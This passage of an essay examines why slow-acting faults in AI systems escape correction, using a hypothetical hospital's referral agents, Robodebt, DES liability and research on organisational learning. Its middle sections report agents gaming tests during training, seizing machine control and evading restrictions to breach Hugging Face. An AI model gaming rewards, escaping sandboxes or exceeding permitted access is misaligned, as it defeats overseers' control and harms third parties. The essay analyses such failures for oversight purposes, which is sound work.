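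Even the 2025 findings did not all lead to action. HHS OIG recommended that the agency that runs Medicare have its hospital inspectors prioritize an existing rule on quality improvement. The agency neither accepted nor rejected the recommendation, and HHS OIG closed it as unimplemented in November 2025.

### Why slow faults remain

An organisation that repairs faults as it notices them will gradually be left with the ones it misses. Suppose a system starts with 100 quick faults, whose harm appears at once, and 100 slow ones. In each round of repair, engineers fix 80 per cent of the remaining quick faults and 4.2 per cent of the remaining slow ones.

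| | Quick faults | Slow faults | Slow faults as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| After round 1 | 20 | 96 | 83% |
| After round 2 | 4 | 92 | 96% |
| After round 3 | 1 | 88 | 99% |

The number of faults has fallen by 56 per cent, although anyone who judges the system by its visible failures will see an improvement of 99 per cent. Nearly all the remaining faults are slow, and at this rate it would take 17 rounds to remove half the slow faults. If each round of updates also introduced five new slow faults, there would be more slow faults after three rounds than at the start.

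In the model, a fault has one chance of correction per round, but a fault that harms many people may have more. If each of the hospital's 20 excess patients had an independent 4.2 per cent chance of leading to a correction, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.958²⁰, or about 58 per cent. However, all 20 cases depend on the same audit and logs, so if the hospital has deleted the logs, none of the cases can lead to a correction.

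Training can create a similar imbalance inside a model, because the reward for finishing a task arrives long before any harm does. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a weakness in the test setup, copied the original and received a positive reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time. Its interface didn't allow this, so the agent took full control of the machine and changed the time there.

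OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more frequent during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* calls this more uncomfortable than the security failures. Because the increase happened during training, the model may have learned the habit from rewards, but a rising rate in a single run doesn't prove it.

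### Learning the wrong lesson

Suppose the hospital had hired a booking clerk in mid-April because patients were complaining about waits. The clinic abandoned its template that week, which shortened the waits, but the managers would have credited the clerk. If another clinic adopted the template a year later, the waits would return and the hospital would hire a second clerk. If the managers had found no explanation in April, they would have had a reason to keep looking for the cause.

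*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988), a review of research on how organisations use experience, calls this superstitious learning. People feel strongly that they have learned something, but they have connected the wrong action with the outcome. This happens easily when results barely depend on what anyone does. After 14 April, almost any measure at the hospital would have appeared to work.

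Levitt and March add that people look for causes close to their effects in time and place, and assume that big effects have big causes. The investigators will therefore find it easier to blame a late-stage diagnosis in November on a shortage of specialists in October than on its actual origin, one missing word in March.

More experience doesn't necessarily help. *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions* examined mergers of American banks. The more highly managers rated the success of their earlier acquisitions, the worse the next one tended to perform. This effect grew as they gained experience, but it was weaker in firms that managed their knowledge more systematically. Like late harms, mergers are rare for any one company and their results are hard to judge.

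A delay between a decision and its full effect can also make a wrong explanation appear right. In *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, Repenning and Sterman (2002) studied two improvement programmes at an American car maker. One cut the average manufacturing time for electronic parts from about 15 days to less than one. The other, meant to improve product development, missed most of its goals. Managers blamed this on a lack of discipline among the engineers, while the engineers said they had no time for the new methods on top of their normal work.

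Repenning and Sterman built a model of how such a belief confirms itself:

1. Output falls short, and managers conclude that the workers aren't trying hard enough.
2. They increase the pressure, and workers find the time by skipping maintenance and improvement.
3. Output rises at once, which seems to prove the managers right.
4. The neglected process slowly gets worse and output falls again, so managers apply more pressure.

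At the hospital, managers who blamed slow clerks might tell them to clear the queue faster. The clerks could stop comparing summaries with letters to save time. Waits would fall within days, but the hospital would lose its best chance of noticing the missing word.

Repenning and Sterman also distinguish defects from the process problems that produce them. Giving one patient an earlier appointment corrects a defect, while repairing the summariser prevents further ones. Organisations tend to prefer correcting defects because the results are quick, certain and easy to see. As one manager told them, "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened."

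This evidence comes from 64 interviews conducted at one company after both programmes had ended, supplemented by production data and documents. It supports the mechanism but can't show how common it is, and none of it directly concerns AI systems.

### The warnings of May to July 2026

Poor records explain only some failures to correct a problem. OpenAI, for example, had records of its agents' activity weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and several of its staff had seen signs of trouble.

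| Date in 2026 | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not reach the leaders of the July response in a form they could use |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation |
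| 5 July | After a server failure, responders found an unauthorised user and software that let agents run commands | They took the server offline, removed shared passwords, blocked the known weakness and built a replacement |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the evaluation, and connected it with Hugging Face the next day |

The first warning came about 46 days before agents broke into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the second came 14 days before. The June responders had identified the message board eight days before the 5 July incident, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled that incident did not know about it. Two groups in the company therefore had information that the people deciding whether to restart the evaluations lacked.

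The July repair addressed only the route the agents had taken. In Repenning and Sterman's terms, OpenAI corrected a defect but not the process problem, which was the agents' tendency to look for ways around restrictions and share what they found. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had regained internet access through another weakness and replaced the message board that the rebuild had erased.

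It is harder to say what would have happened if staff had acted sooner. Stopping one evaluation on 27 June might only have delayed the attack, because the model had already been trained with the board available. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The press accounts rely on OpenAI's report, so they don't independently confirm who knew what.

On 27 June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause the activity if its monitors raise a severe alert and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who may order a pause.

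OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitors with knowledge of the incident. An alert would also have helped only if people had responded differently than they did in June.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an older case in which the last step of the chain failed for years. The government used the scheme to find people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. From 2015 it compared the income recipients had reported with their annual tax records, and in 2016 it automated most of the process. If someone didn't supply payslips, the system divided their annual income equally among the year's 26 fortnights.

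Suppose a woman earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The system would spread that income evenly over the year, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the fortnights when she earned nothing. It could then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to. Many people paid such debts and only learned that they had never owed the money when the government announced refunds in 2020.

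The fault was easy to understand, and the government had ample warning:

- **Late 2014:** government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way did not fit the law.
- **January 2017:** complaints about false debts became national news.
- **March 2017:** a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government neither appealed nor changed the scheme.
- **2019:** a woman challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and the welfare agency recalculated it as zero, which allowed it to avoid a ruling.
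- **November 2019:** the government conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and the court declared her debt invalid. In the same month the government stopped raising debts on averaging alone.
- **May 2020:** the government promised to refund 721 million dollars, covering about 470,000 debts.

A lawsuit that the government expected to lose forced the change, 32 months after the tribunal's ruling. A royal commission set out the history in 2023. Cancelling the first woman's debt had corrected her case while protecting the scheme, so an institution can correct a high proportion of individual cases without correcting the system at all.

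Robodebt used a simple calculation, and nobody needed replay to find the cause. But the government had a financial reason to continue, and people with little money had to challenge it. The case therefore counts against the idea that better tracing is enough. The pass rate of 0.7 for acting on a finding may be far too high when the organisation that must act benefits from the fault.

### Withdrawing a product on statistical evidence

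A system can be corrected without the five-step chain. The maker of Vioxx withdrew the drug without anyone having to prove which patients it had harmed, and the hospital could likewise stop using its agents.

Suppose handling referrals by hand would cause three extra late diagnoses every six weeks, because staff are slower. If the agents were responsible for the excess in spring, they caused about 20 extra late diagnoses in six weeks. If the same conditions could return, withdrawing the agents is the less harmful choice when the chance that they were responsible exceeds 3/20, or 15 per cent. That threshold is far below the standard of proof an injured patient would have to meet.

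For this decision, the hospital would need to know only how many patients each version of the agents handled, when each version was in use, and how many patients received a late diagnosis. It could keep these figures for decades without keeping the letters.

But with so little information, the hospital can't tell which part to withdraw. In the replay, correcting the summary alone only lowered the share of late appointments from 95 to 90 per cent, so withdrawing just the summariser would have achieved little. The hospital would have to stop using all three agents, and their suppliers would still not know what to repair. Small hospitals may also never see enough cases to get a clear signal.

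### Repairing known hazards before they do harm

Engineers can also find a fault by testing for it, without waiting for the harm to appear. *MemFail*, for example, tests whether summaries lose the severity of a warning. A hospital that ran such a test on 3 March could have repaired the summariser that day.

This could greatly reduce the selection effect. Suppose there are 100 slow faults, and in each round testing removes 30 per cent of those remaining, then the chain from harm to correction removes 4.2 per cent of the rest. After three rounds, 100 × (0.7 × 0.958)³ ≈ 30 remain, compared with 88 without testing.

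For this approach, the hospital needs records of test results, near misses, software changes and failures at other organisations, but it doesn't have to trace any victims. Levitt and March describe a similar method for rare and serious events, in which organisations supplement their limited experience by working out what might have happened. They caution that these invented histories introduce errors of their own.

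Testing can catch a hazard only if somebody has thought of it. The hospital could test for lost words and still miss the ranking agent's note, which was a plausible statement that happened to be harmful. Hazards that nobody has imagined become known mainly through the harm they cause, so testing reduces the need to trace late harms but doesn't remove it.

### Sharing liability when the cause is uncertain

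Courts can make companies pay for late harms even when nobody can identify the company responsible. The leading case is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1980. Between 1941 and 1971, doctors prescribed the synthetic hormone DES to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer at least ten or twelve years after exposure. Around 200 companies had sold the drug, and Judith Sindell could not find out which one had made the doses her mother took.

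The court allowed her to sue without this proof if the companies she named had together sold a substantial share of the DES in question. Each company then had to pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it could not have made her mother's doses. Because every company had sold the same drug, each would pay for roughly the harm it had caused when averaged over many cases.

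Three of the seven judges dissented, objecting that a company might have to pay a woman it had never harmed and that the majority had not defined a substantial share. Supreme courts in Iowa and Illinois later rejected the approach. In 1988 the California court limited it by ruling that a company owes only its own share, even if the patient can't recover the rest from anyone else. In 1989 New York's highest court went further than California's, using shares of the national market and holding companies liable even if they could prove they had not made the particular pills.

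The approach suits AI systems less well than DES, because summarisers differ in risk. Suppose three companies supply 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the summaries in a region, and only the smallest company's product drops the word "urgent". If damages were divided by market share, the two careful companies would pay 80 per cent of them, and the careless company would have less reason to improve.

At the hospital, everyone knows who supplied the agents, but not which patients the agents harmed. If a court required causation to be more likely than not and applied the audit's probability of one third to each of the 60 patients, it would award them nothing. It could instead award each patient a third of her loss. If each loss were €90,000, the awards would total 60 × €30,000 = €1.8 million, the same as full compensation for 20 patients. The suppliers would then pay the estimated cost of the fault,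 but the patients it harmed would receive too little and the others too much.

To divide liability by market share, a court needs dated sales or usage figures for each product and evidence that the products were equally dangerous. To set proportional payments, it needs exposure records and a sound estimate of the relative risk. Both methods require much less than a full log. They give companies a financial reason to look for faults, but an engineer still needs technical evidence to know what to change.

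### Checking a repair that takes effect late

When the hospital repairs the summariser and removes the note in December, it can't use the rate of late diagnoses to check whether the repair worked. The rate had already returned to normal when the clinic changed its template in April, so the repair should not visibly change it. If the managers take the normal rate as proof that the repair worked, they will be learning superstitiously again.

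They can check the immediate effect instead. If 100 letters lost the word in spring, the hospital should run all 100 through the repaired agents and see whether each patient now gets an early appointment. It should test the whole sequence of agents, because even a perfect summary would not have helped a patient while the note remained. It should then test letters from other clinics, in case the repair has introduced a new fault. If 300 randomly chosen letters pass without an error, the hospital can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

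Such tests should also try routes that the original fault did not take. According to OpenAI's timeline, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. About 35 hours later, agents reached the internet through the same software. The absence of alarms is also weak evidence that a fix worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its monitoring tool.

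An early appointment is only a stand-in for the outcome that matters, so someone should eventually check the diagnoses as well. Suppose another hospital still receives letters in the old template and repairs its agents in December. If the repair lowers its rate of late diagnoses from 3 to 2 per cent, the number of patients it needs in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change is approximately

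(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.03 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.98)/(0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

With 2,000 referrals every six weeks, it would take about 80 days to collect that many patients after the repair. Following the last of them for 220 days, as in the original audit, brings the total to 300 days. The first hospital's affected group contains only 2,000 patients, so even an unlimited number of later patients would give it at most about a 75 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size.

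Before making the repair, the second hospital should choose the date of the comparison and the result that would count as failure. An unusually high count tends to be followed by a lower one by chance, so a hospital that checks the figures whenever it likes will often find an improvement. The second hospital also has to keep the logs until the comparison is over. With six-month retention, it would delete the first records made after the repair about four months too early.

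Levitt and March warn that an organisation that keeps making changes before understanding the last one is likely to drift at random. Ideally, the hospital should leave the agents unchanged for those 300 days. That is rarely possible when a provider may retire a model with 60 days' notice, so the hospital should at least record every change and compare patients by version.

It should also turn the 100 letters into a permanent test for every new version. Levitt and March point out that organisations have difficulty retrieving old knowledge they seldom use, and a routine preserves a lesson without the history behind it. A short explanation of the late diagnoses, stored with the test, would give a future engineer a reason to keep the test when the old template seems obsolete.
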